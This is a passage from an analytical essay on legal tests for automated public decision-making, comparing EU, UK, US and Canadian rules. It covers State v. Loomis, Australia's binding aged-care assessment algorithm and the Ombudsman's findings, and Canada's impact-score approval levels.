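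Designing the system does not count either, because designers finish their work long before anyone applies the system to a particular applicant. The nurses who set the points in the home-care tool may have exercised judgement about every future case, as Ferrari Zumbini's account of discretion suggests, but under the ICO's approach they were not involved in any of the decisions. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The law firm expects that courts will have to take the eventual statutory code into account.

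The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an analyst could override it, even if she never used that power. Since Parliament chose different words for everyone else, a court has good reason to require more of reviewers elsewhere than an unused power to override.

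### "A principal basis" and partial automation

American federal agencies classify AI as high-impact under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Executive Office of the President to agency heads. AI is high-impact if an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for deciding or doing something with legal or otherwise important consequences for matters such as civil rights, health and safety, or access to government services. AI can meet this definition "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action", so adding an official's signature does not by itself take a system outside it.

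Because the definition says "a principal basis", an output can be one of several, and an agency cannot avoid the definition just by pointing to another good reason for its decision. The memorandum does not specify how much weight makes a basis "principal". It lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including fraud detection in government services and the allocation of care under public insurance. But the presumption covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis, so the list does not show how much weight is enough. An official can also record in writing that a listed use does not meet the definition.

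The memorandum excludes software that follows only human-defined rules. The American test would therefore not cover the nurses' points table, even if caseworkers followed it every time, but it could cover a machine-learning tool that produced the same scores.

Canada's directive covers both kinds of tool. It applies when a department uses a system "to fully or partially automate an administrative decision". Any contribution to the decision is enough, so nobody has to measure how heavily the officer relied on the system. According to the Government of Canada's guide, such contributions include making one of a series of decisions that lead to the final one.

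Arguments about the directive's scope are therefore more likely to concern what the software does. The directive covers software that sorts applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria, but not software that sorts them by province of residence under a clear legislative rule. It also covers a small pilot if the outputs contribute to decisions about real people. In both countries, a system that meets the test needs safeguards and internal approval, but the test itself does not prohibit automation.

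### How could anyone tell whether a score was determinative?

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had to draw a similar line in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis, charged in connection with a drive-by shooting, denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool, which rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not properly challenge the score because the vendor kept its method secret.

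The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges could use COMPAS scores. Judges could consider the scores but could not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also could not treat a score as the "determinative factor" in deciding whether someone could be supervised safely and effectively in the community. They had to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence.

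The court also required any pre-sentence report containing COMPAS scores to warn judges in writing that the method was secret, that the scores described groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The report also had to state that some studies had questioned whether the tool disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk, and that its developers had not designed it for sentencing. These warnings may make a judge more sceptical, but they do not show how much weight the judge gave the score.

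The sentencing judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but the judge had already seen the score and could not sentence Loomis again without having seen it. The judge had also given several reasons for the sentence. If the crime and Loomis's history were enough to justify prison, the score was not determinative, though it might still have been "a principal basis" in the American federal sense.

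A reviewer can rarely tell from a single file whether the AI recommendation was in effect the decision, but comparing a large number of files can help. Suppose the home-care department advises caseworkers to approve applicants who score 80 or more. Applicants who score 79 and 81 should have very similar needs. If caseworkers approve 30 per cent of those on 79 and 85 per cent of those on 81, the cut-off is probably determining many of the results. An analyst could check this using only scores and outcomes.

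A high rate of agreement with the tool is weaker evidence that a caseworker relies on it. If the tool is fairly good and most cases are easy, she might reach the same result in 90 per cent of cases without seeing the score. Agreement of 92 per cent when she does see it would then be little evidence of reliance. The department could estimate the first figure by hiding the score in a random sample of files. It should also examine low scores separately, since the ICO's hiring managers gave real attention to strong candidates and much less to weak ones.

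Even a good study of this kind, or an experiment on how officials use recommendations, describes only how caseworkers generally behave. An applicant who wants to know whether the score determined her refusal would still need evidence about her own case.

### The caseworker under all four tests

Suppose the home-care tool uses machine learning and the same department could work under either set of rules. Under one, the caseworker reads the file and forms a view before looking at the score, and she departs from the score in some cases. Under the other, she confirms 60 scores an hour, so she has one minute per applicant, which is not enough time to read the medical reports.

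| Test | Reads the file first | Confirms 60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| EU: she draws "strongly" on the score | Probably not met | Probably met |
| UK: no "meaningful human involvement" | Not met, if she understands the tool and can change the result | Met |
| US: the score is "a principal basis" | Depends on its weight | Met |
| Canada: full or partial automation | Met | Met |

All four tests would probably cover the caseworker who confirms 60 scores an hour, but the consequences would differ. Because the tool uses health data, the European and British departments would generally need either the applicants' explicit consent or a law authorising the automation on grounds of substantial public interest. The American and Canadian departments could continue if they met the requirements for the system.

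The tests give different results for the careful caseworker. The Canadian directive applies as soon as the score appears on her screen. Under the American test, the score is hard to call a principal basis if she uses it only to check whether she has missed something, but it may well be one if it determines how soon care begins. The British test depends on her work in each case, so she could agree with every low score and still be meaningfully involved. Under SCHUFA, refusing every low-scoring case might look like strong reliance on the score, and the department would want other evidence, such as notes she wrote before seeing it.

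Her careful reading may also come too late. If the software sorts the queue, low-scoring applicants might wait three months before she opens their files. She then decides on their care independently, but no official decided that they should wait. If the delay affects them seriously enough, the sorting itself could count as a solely automated decision in the European Union or the UK.

If caseworkers are meaningfully involved in a decision, a British department avoids the special safeguards for automated decisions, but it still has duties under public law. In *Tameside*, a 1970s case about a minister who ordered a council to reorganise its schools, the House of Lords required the minister to take reasonable steps to obtain the information he needed. Huq (2026) relies on this case in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* to argue that where AI materially influences a decision, those steps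 include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

However, courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, has questioned whether this standard is strict enough for decisions involving AI. Huq replies that the standard can adapt, because when officials rely substantially on a system, information about its reliability becomes central to a rational decision. That seems right, but an applicant would still have to show how much the officials relied on the system.

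### When the records are missing

A serious practical objection to the European, British and American tests is that they depend on facts agencies rarely record. A typical file might contain the score and the result, but not whether the caseworker opened the medical reports, how long she spent on them, or what she would have decided without the score. The applicant knows even less. An agency could benefit from keeping poor records, since nobody could prove that its officials were rubber-stamping.

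One option is to require the agency to prove that its decisions were not solely automated. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's basic principles, as the Court of Justice of the European Union noted in SCHUFA. The ICO's draft guidance tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO had said years earlier that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and could not demonstrate a genuine assessment. Missing records would then weaken the agency's case rather than the applicant's, but only if a regulator or court examined the matter.

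Another response is to give applicants a right to an explanation. Ferrari Zumbini reports that a French agency must explain on request how, and to what extent, an algorithm contributed to a decision. This gives the applicant something to challenge, although the agency is describing its own conduct. Ferrari Zumbini also suggests that an official who departs from a score should explain why, while one who agrees may simply cite the algorithm's criteria. That would save work, but it would give busy caseworkers a reason to agree with the score and leave the least evidence in the cases where rubber-stamping is most likely.

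Asking officials to certify their own involvement would not help much, since a caseworker can tick a box marked "I have considered the full file" without reading it. Records of which documents she opened, and when, would be harder to produce without doing some of the work.

Canada's directive applies regardless of how much officials rely on a tool, so nobody has to measure reliance. It therefore covers some tools that barely affect the result, and it treats careful and hurried caseworkers alike. That is acceptable for a rule that requires agencies to test a system or tell people about it, because those duties are useful in both cases. A prohibition needs a narrower criterion, and the agency should have to prove that its officials are really making the decisions, because it controls the records and the caseworkers' workload.

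## Can officials be required to follow the system's result?

Since 1 November 2025, officials who set home-care funding for older Australians have had to accept an algorithm's result even when they think it is clinically wrong. An official who substituted her own view would be acting without authority. By contrast, a caseworker who confirms 60 scores an hour is at fault because the statute requires her to use her own judgement and she does not.

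### The Integrated Assessment Tool

The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, an application that assessors use for Support at Home, the Australian programme that funds care in older people's own homes. The algorithm is "rules-based", according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, so it does not adjust itself as new cases come in.

Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that a trained assessor visits or telephones the older person and asks about their health, mobility and circumstances. The assessor enters the answers and, if needed, uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests and questionnaires, covering areas such as memory, depression and incontinence. One algorithm turns this information into a funding classification, and another assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person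 waits for care.

A human official still formally makes the decision. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) explained the legal basis in internal papers later released under freedom of information law. An assessment delegate approves access to funded care under section 65 of the Aged Care Act 2024 and decides the classification level under section 78. But the level must follow the "criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules", and for home care the algorithm applies them.

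The assessor can therefore use judgement when recording answers, but cannot change the level the system produces from them. Suppose a woman can get out of her chair on the morning of the visit but says she often cannot. The assessor decides how to record that, and that decision may change the level. But if the assessor is confident that every answer is right and still thinks the level is too low, she can do nothing about it.

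### How the department removed the override

Liao reports that early departmental guidance promised assessors an override, but the department withdrew it before the tool went live. Just before the new Act took effect, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing issued a revised assessment manual that limited overrides to a few situations. Assessors could still recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a permanent place in residential care. They could not move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another, such as from level 3 to level 4.

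According to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, released emails show that the department warned the minister, Sam Rae, about this three days before the launch. Rae said in March 2026 that the tool was "doing a good job".

The department justified the limits to assessors by saying they would ensure "consistent and equitable outcomes for clients". It has also argued that aged-care money is limited and that a standard method shares it out fairly. In its talking points, it stressed that the algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments.

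Those assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data for the department, and its report is among the released papers. Taylor Fry considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. Its review did not cover whether the system could replace the human decision-maker. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect anyone's funding, and it urged the department to validate the data further.

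The review also found gaps. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the incontinence and depression scales, probably because few met the criteria for using them, and assessors rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial. None of this shows that the algorithm is wrong, but the trial collected data for building the algorithm and did not test the finished version. Liao reports that a Senate hearing established that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department also cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to adjust the classification algorithm.

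### Reviews, complaints and the Ombudsman

People who disagree with a decision can ask the department to review it. Liao reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of them. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. (These outcomes add up to 541, which leaves 65 unexplained.)

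Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of the decisions that they either affirmed or changed. That is a high proportion, but we cannot infer from it how often the algorithm is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, and a reviewer may have changed a decision because an assessor entered something incorrectly. The rise in requests is better evidence of dissatisfaction, although a new programme with new funding levels would probably have produced some increase anyway.

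People with motor neurone disease can deteriorate within months, but the tool repeatedly underestimated how urgent their cases were. In MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), the charity's chief executive, Clare Sullivan, worried that an inquiry into complaints would not examine the algorithm itself. The government announced a priority pathway for the disease on 3 June, but problems remained in other cases. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) described a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait the algorithm had assigned him.

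The government later added an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can use it to change the information in the system, but the algorithm still determines the level. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported in early July that critics were not satisfied. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the pathway "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates involved and clearer ways to appeal.

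The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in April and published the results on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The public could not tell from the available information how an assessor's entries produced a result, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was for the government to explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms behind them and give people a way to seek review. The other was for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

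The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment result. The Ombudsman also pointed out that the department had carried out its trials and consultations on older versions of the tool, under previous law.

The investigation did not determine whether the results were clinically correct or how often people received a wrong one. Its findings are about administration and would hold even if the algorithm were usually right. They cannot settle the dispute between a minister who thinks the tool works well and clinicians who disagree.

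The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets classifications and priorities, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

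Anne Ruston, the opposition's health and aged-care spokesperson in the Senate, introduced a bill that would go further and let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output when their clinical judgement contradicts it. Decision notices would have to explain how the assessor used the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm had made a mistake could ask for a reassessment. The petition's organiser writes that the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee is also examining the whole programme, including whether people can get the services they need to live safely at home. Its *Support at Home Program* (2025) gave 24 November 2026 as the reporting date.

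### Fettered discretion and removed discretion

An instruction never to depart from an algorithm seems at first to be a clear case of fettering. The British government lost *Blundell* because officials always deducted the maximum from a person's benefit. In *Green v Daniels* (1977), the High Court of Australia considered an instruction that school-leavers could not receive unemployment benefit until the summer holidays ended. The Act required each claimant to be out of work, willing to work and taking reasonable steps to find a job. Justice Stephen held that the department could not replace that test with a date in a manual.

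But an official can only fetter a discretion that she has. In both cases, the legislature had given officials a choice and the department had taken it away. A legislature can instead settle the matter itself, for example by providing that everyone over 80 receives a fixed sum. An official who then pays that sum without considering the individual has done nothing wrong. The legislature can also let a minister make rules that fix the answer, provided the rules stay within the power the Act grants.

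In Australian home care, section 78 requires the delegate to follow the prescribed method, so the manual's ban on overrides only restates the law. The Ombudsman likewise found that the current law gives assessors no authority to replace the result. If section 78 had let the delegate choose "an appropriate level", the ban would probably have been unlawful, however much the department valued consistency. A department that wants its officials to follow a tool's result should therefore check that an Act or valid rules removed their discretion, because a manual, a supplier contract or a greyed-out box on a screen cannot remove it.

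American law reached a similar position with printed tables. The Social Security Administration adopted a grid that combined a claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience, and directed officials to find the person disabled or not disabled. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the grid, although the statute called for individual decisions. The agency could decide by rule whether suitable jobs existed in the national economy, because that was a general question that did not need to be argued in every case. Officials still had to assess each claimant's abilities on the evidence, and the grid did not apply to people whose limitations it did not describe. The Australian tool also leaves the facts to a person, but it has no equivalent exception for cases that do not fit its categories.

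Binding results can still be challenged legally. An older person can argue that the rules go beyond the Act, that the software does not apply the rules correctly, or that the assessor recorded the wrong facts. Errors in the software are hard to show without access to the algorithm, so publishing it matters more for a binding tool than for an advisory one. However, if the rules are valid and the software follows them, a result can be legally correct even if it is clinically absurd.

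### Evaluative determinations in disability insurance

Australia is taking another approach with its National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The government introduced an amending bill on 14 May 2026. The bill was 109 pages long and came with nearly 300 pages of explanatory material that courts may use to interpret it, according to the Justice and Equity Centre's *NDIS 'Future Generations' Bill* (2026). It was the third in a series of disability reforms (Parliamentary Library, *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26*, 2026), and the government presented it as protecting the scheme for the future.

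The bill expressly let computers make "evaluative determinations", and the scheme has many open standards that require them. AFDO's *Securing the NDIS for Future Generations Bill* (2026), a submission by a federation of disability organisations, discussed whether a support is "reasonable and necessary", whether it is value for money and what it is reasonable to expect of a person's family, and had a separate section on automated decisions. Reasonable people disagree about how much care a tired parent can be expected to provide, and anyone programming a computer to determine this would have to settle the disagreement in advance or train a model on officials' past decisions.

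Two parliamentary committees examined the bill, and the Senate committee raised concerns in an interim report on 23 June. The government responded with an addendum to its explanatory memorandum and, on 1 July, with amendments it called "targeted refinements", as AFDO (2026) recorded in a supplementary submission. The Senate passed the bill on 18 August by 28 votes to 12, the House passed it the next day, and it became law on 20 August. Weisenberger (2026), a strong critic of the law, writes in *Robodebt encore?* that the Act gives decision-making powers to a computer program and removes a right of appeal. She also notes official denials about automation.

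The aged-care rules for home care make the algorithm's method part of the legal test, so a result that follows the method is correct by definition. By contrast, a clause that only lets a computer apply an open standard leaves that standard in place. If the program classes a support as unnecessary when it is plainly necessary, the decision is legally wrong, and a tribunal or court with the power to review it could say so. This second kind of clause may therefore protect a disabled person better, even though it sounds more alarming, provided she can get the decision reviewed.

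That proviso matters because an open standard will help few people if the Act removes appeals for the decisions that computers make. Going to court is slow and expensive, and judges do not normally decide what support somebody needs. The government can also narrow the standard itself. In its submission, AFDO objected to ministerial powers to issue "support determinations" and set funding caps, which could turn an open question into a fixed one without any computer. The power to automate also does not show how the scheme will use it. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a move towards planning tools that generate a budget after someone has assessed a participant's needs. Such a tool could inform a planner's decision or replace it.

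Germany avoids the problem by generally excluding discretionary and evaluative decisions from full automation. Australia has twice decided that such decisions can be suitable for software. In one case it replaced the judgement with a method, and in the other it let a computer make the judgement.

### Reasons to make the result binding

Equal treatment is the best argument for a binding result. Suppose two women of 84 have the same illnesses, live alone and give the same answers. One woman's assessor thinks the home-care levels are too low and moves people up whenever she can, while the other's assessor trusts the tool. If both assessors may override the result, the first woman gets more care only because she had a different assessor.

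Overrides also tend to help people who know how to ask. A retired lawyer whose daughter attends the assessment can explain why level 4 is too low, while a man with poor English and no family may accept whatever the assessor tells him. Some assessors will also resist pressure better than others. If assessors cannot change the level, they cannot give in to a persistent family, a friend or a care provider that would profit from a larger package.

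The department also has financial reasons to limit overrides. It planned to use the trial data for preliminary budget costings as well as for the classification system, because it can forecast spending only if it knows roughly how many people will be at each level. Assessors who see people's needs first-hand would probably override upwards more often than downwards. With a fixed budget, this would make everyone else wait longer. The department also awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts to organisations that carry out assessments, and it has an interest in making them all apply the same standard.

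Speed is a weaker argument for making the result binding. ANAO reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for 53.5 days on average, but an assessor still has to visit and ask the questions when the result is binding.

Requiring officials to follow the result also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. An algorithm gives the same result for the same entries, but two assessors may enter different things about the same person. Experts disagree even when they use well-developed tests, and the errors compound when an algorithm combines several tests (Aged Care Insite). Suppose an assessment uses five tests, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a seriously wrong score. The chance that at least one is seriously wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Not every wrong score would change the funding level, and some errors would cancel out. Still, a binding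 result moves some of the inconsistency to the earlier assessment stage, where it is harder to see.

Requiring officials to follow the result may also encourage a new kind of inconsistency. An assessor who knows that one more "cannot do without help" would lift a frail man to the next level will be tempted to tick it even if it is untrue. Honest assessors would then get worse results for their clients than those who tick it falsely, and the department would set its budget using unreliable data.

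### Reasons to let officials depart from it

Any set of rules omits something, and the assessor visiting a person at home may be the only one who notices. For example, a clinician knows that a man with motor neurone disease who can still climb the stairs may soon be unable to. A tool that mainly measures what he can do today will rank him behind someone who is frailer but stable. The government corrected this problem for motor neurone disease after months of campaigning, but people with rarer conditions will not have a national charity to campaign for them.

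Supporters of binding results can reply that the government should improve the rules, so that everyone with the same condition benefits. That is right in the long run, and better than hoping each assessor will notice the omission. But the man cannot wait for the next revision, and the department will learn of the omission sooner if assessors can act on it and record why.

A rule against overriding the algorithm with clinical judgement is also hard to defend when nobody has compared the two. Aged Care Insite notes that no studies show how well these integrated assessments predict the services people later need. The same article warns that the algorithm may give systematically less funding than experts would. If so, the government could reduce the average package without announcing a cut, and each family would see only its own result. This has not been established, and the Ombudsman did not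 investigate it.

Requiring officials to follow the result also weakens accountability. When results were criticised, the department attributed errors to the human assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The independent member of parliament Monique Ryan replied that the department had missed the point. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that she had already put the clinicians' complaint to Rae in February, asking whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". Assessors can fairly be held responsible for what they enter, but not for a level that they believe is wrong and are not allowed to change. Neither can the delegate who signs it. The people who wrote and approved the rules should answer for it, but an older person rarely learns who they are.

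The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) treats human oversight, transparency and accessible review as essential where automated decisions affect people's care and its cost. Each of these safeguards can partly make up for the lack of another. People might fare better under a binding tool with published rules and quick, independent review than under a secret tool that a hurried assessor may override. Australia launched its tool without letting assessors override it and without adequate transparency, and the review it offered was mostly of a decision the law had already fixed.

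### Designs in between

A government can let assessors change the system's result but require them to record why. Under Ruston's bill, the assessor who met the person could vary the result, which is quick and uses what she saw. If she also had to record her reasons, the department could look for patterns. Forty overrides that mention the same disease, for example, would show that the rules need changing. But explaining a disagreement takes longer than accepting a result, so a busy assessor will let some wrong levels stand. A generous assessor may also soon learn which phrases nobody questions and use them to justify unwarranted changes.

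The Ombudsman's recommendation would give the power to delegates instead. A smaller group of decision-makers can apply a more consistent standard, and a delegate who has not visited the family at home is under less pressure from them. An agency could even reserve the power for a few senior delegates. It would then need a deadline for deciding escalated cases, because a decision that takes two months is useless to someone whose illness is progressing quickly.

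The current escalation pathway has a different limit, which is that it helps only when the assessor entered the wrong information or left something out. If the information is right but the rules handle it badly, somebody would have to adjust the answers until the algorithm gave the desired level. That would be a hidden override, and it would leave a misleading record of the person's health.

The route planned for January 2027 is for exceptional circumstances, so who can use it will depend largely on how officials interpret "exceptional". A man with a unique combination of illnesses would presumably qualify. But if the algorithm undervalues a common problem, such as early dementia in people who live alone, thousands of people will have the same complaint and none of their cases will be exceptional. The Ombudsman's test is whether the result is clinically inappropriate, which avoids this difficulty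 because the number of people affected does not matter.

Another possibility is to allow overrides only in the applicant's favour, as the Migration Act does when a program malfunctions. People can then ask for a second look without risking what they have, and officials cannot use the power to save money. This works well for a benefit that everyone who qualifies receives, but less well for a priority category, because moving one person up the queue moves others back without giving them a chance to object. The government also has to pay for every mistake that favours an applicant, because officials cannot correct it.

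For funding levels, the most defensible arrangement is probably to use the algorithm's result by default but let a delegate substitute another, with written reasons, when the result is clinically inappropriate. The department could let delegates move someone by one level and require a senior colleague's agreement for larger changes, which would limit the cost and the scope for favouritism. It should also publish how often and in which regions delegates override the result, so that outsiders can see whether similar people still get similar care.

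The scope of the power to override the algorithm should depend on how often the algorithm is wrong, which the independent review could investigate. It could take a random sample of completed assessments, remove the algorithm's result and ask several experienced clinicians to set a level for each. If the clinicians mostly agreed with one another but disagreed with the algorithm, the case for a broad power to override would be strong. If they disagreed with one another as much as with the algorithm, the government would have a much better argument for making the algorithm's result binding.

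## Who inside an agency approves a system, and how high must approval go?

Somebody has to decide that a tool is ready to use, whether its result binds officials or only informs them. Statutes rarely name that person. Where an Australian Act authorises full automation, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel expects the person who arranges it to be "someone senior". Decision support usually doesn't need a clause in a statute, so the approver's rank depends on the government's internal rules.

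In Canada, a system with a higher risk score needs approval from a more senior official. The United States tells its agencies to let officials at the lowest suitable level accept risk. For police facial recognition, the European Union also requires a court, or another authority whose decision binds the police, to authorise individual uses.

### Canada's impact score

Canada's directive on automated decision-making makes an assistant deputy minister responsible for each system. This senior civil servant runs a group of programmes and ranks one step below the deputy head, who runs the department. Before launch, the programme must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to control it.

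The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns up to 169 points for answers to its risk questions. Questions about data account for 55 points and cover matters such as whether the system uses personal information. Questions about impact account for another 52 and cover the system's effects on people's rights, health and income, and how reversible those effects are. The rest come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The total, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level, which determines who must approve it.

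| Level | Impact | Score | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | High | 51–75% | Deputy head |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | Treasury Board |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, requires a Level IV system to have approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers outside the department. The 2023 directive had the same approvers as the draft for Levels III and IV but required no approval at Levels I and II. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) described adding approval at those levels as a clarification that the assistant deputy minister "needs to approve the system".

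The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to "strengthen senior-level accountability", according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Mabkhout's legal analysis of the amended text, *Directive* (2026), confirms that a department must now approve the final assessment before launch, and that the requirements in the directive's table of impact levels include approval to operate.

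### A system that scores 55 per cent

Suppose the home-care department is Canadian and its priority tool scores 93 of the 169 risk points. That is 55 per cent, which puts the tool at Level III, so the deputy head must approve it.

The department's answers about mitigation can change this. They can earn up to 77 points, for measures such as audit trails, checks on data quality and a way for applicants to challenge the result. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of those points, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. Since 80 per cent of 77 is 61.6, it needs 62 points. The calculation is then:

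93 × 0.85 = 79.05

79.05 ÷ 169 = 46.8 per cent

The tool moves to Level II, so the assistant deputy minister can approve it without the deputy head. (If the deduction meant 15 percentage points, the result would be 40 per cent, also Level II.) The rule that a human must make the final decision no longer applies either, because it starts at Level III.

A department with 61 mitigation points, or 79.2 per cent of the maximum, gets no deduction, while one more point would give it the full deduction. The deduction lowers a system's level only if its original score is fairly close to a boundary. It moves a system from Level III to Level II if the original score is between 51 and about 58 per cent, and from Level IV to Level III if it is between 76 and about 88 per cent. A tool that scores 65 per cent stays at Level III even with the deduction.

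The deduction encourages programmes to build in safeguards early, and a well-protected tool should make fewer uncorrected mistakes. But some mistakes will remain, and a frail applicant who is wrongly refused care suffers just as much even when the tool has good safeguards. A government could reward good safeguards with a quicker review and still have the deputy head approve the tool.

The level of approval required can also change during development. A programme completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says that carrying out the measures a level requires does not change the level, but that a new assessment with updated information can. The pre-launch assessment counts as a new one, so a tool could start at Level III, gain a few mitigation points during development and need only the assistant deputy minister's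 approval by the time it is ready.

### How reliable is the score?

The programme's own staff fill in the questionnaire, and they must choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they cannot answer. A team can therefore lower its score by not investigating. Suppose a team has 88 risk points, or 52 per cent, including four from answers about how the system performs for people with disabilities and whether it relies on sensitive data. If the team had never looked into these matters, it would have 84 points, or 49.7 per cent, and would avoid Level III.

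The same instruction is cautious for mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for safeguards it cannot confirm. Assuming the worst would be safer for risk questions, but it could exaggerate the risk at the design stage, when a team cannot know much about its system. The stricter rule might therefore apply only to the assessment before launch.

Under these weights, severe effects on people are not enough by themselves to require the deputy head's approval. A tool that earned all 52 impact points and no others would score 31 per cent and be at Level II, though no real system would score zero everywhere else. A system also cannot reach Level IV without points for data, because the other five areas add up to only 67 per cent. A simple tool that uses little data to make an irreversible decision could therefore stay below the level that requires the Treasury Board's approval.

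Many of the answers are matters of opinion. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an article about an early version of the tool, reported a critic's view that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. A manager who sees a priority score as a way to organise work may rate its impact as moderate, while an applicant who waits three months for care would probably rate it as high.

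Some low scores reflect sensible design choices that reduce the risk itself. The Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports* reports that an assessment found "little to no impact" from a tool that processes passport applications. The software handles easy approvals, but officers still decide all first-time applications, children's applications and complex files, and only an officer can refuse a passport.

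Other low scores are harder to judge from outside. A machine-learning tool that helps manage Employment Insurance work had a raw score of 30 and was at Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the tool. Under the 2023 directive, a Level I tool needed no approval to operate. Its purpose included giving priority to active claims so that the department could allocate staff efficiently. That may well have little effect on most people, but those lower in the queue wait longer, and the score depends on how seriously the programme takes that wait.

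Mabkhout points out that nobody outside the department has to carry out the assessment, although an expert must separately review systems at Level II and above. She also found only 32 published assessments, while the government's AI register lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. Many of those systems are still under study or do not contribute to administrative decisions, so the gap does not prove that hundreds break the rules. Mabkhout still concludes from it that the directive has so far had a fairly limited effect. If a department does not comply, probably only the assistant deputy minister could face consequences, and only if someone chose to impose them.

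The 2024 proposals would require the assistant deputy minister to approve a summary of how a system is fair, effective and compliant, and to send it to the Secretariat before launch. This would give the Secretariat more information and make it harder for a system to go unnoticed, though the programme would still be describing its own work.

### Accepting risk at the lowest appropriate level

The US government is concerned that approval takes too long. In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President tells agency heads to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks". They must enable trained and accountable officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to identify, assess, reduce and accept the risks of AI. Each agency decides which level that is, so one might choose the head of a division and another the manager of a local office for the same tool.

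An official who accepts a risk signs a decision that the risks remaining after testing and safeguards are tolerable. For high-impact AI, the team first tests the system and writes an impact assessment that covers, among other things, the system's purpose, its data and the harm it might do. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments become part of the assessment, and the official must receive them before signing.

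Suppose the home-care department were an American agency. Its reviewer might write that nobody had tested the tool on people whose illnesses progress quickly. The official could sign anyway, because the memorandum gives the reviewer no veto and does not require a written reply. But her signature on a document that contains the objection would be more useful than one on a form that says only "approved", because she could not later say that nobody had told her.

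The reviewer's independence is limited, however, because she works for the same agency and may report to the manager who wants the tool. In Canada, reviewers of systems at Level II or above can be academics or experts from other public bodies, and the department must publish the review or a summary of it. An outsider has less to lose by objecting but may know less about how caseworkers will use the tool.

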